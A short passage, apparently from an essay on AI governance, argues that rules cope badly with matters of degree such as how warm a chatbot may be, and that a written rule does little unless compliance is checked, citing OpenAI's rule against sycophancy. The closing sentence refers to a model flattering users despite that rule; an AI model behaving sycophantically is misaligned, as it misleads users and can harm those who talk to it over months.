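Rules help less with matters of degree, such as how warm a chatbot may be. Nobody can set the limit in advance, because some warmth is pleasant and the amount that does harm may depend on the user and on how many months they have been talking to the chatbot. A written rule also does little unless someone checks whether the model follows it, as OpenAI found with its rule against sycophancy.
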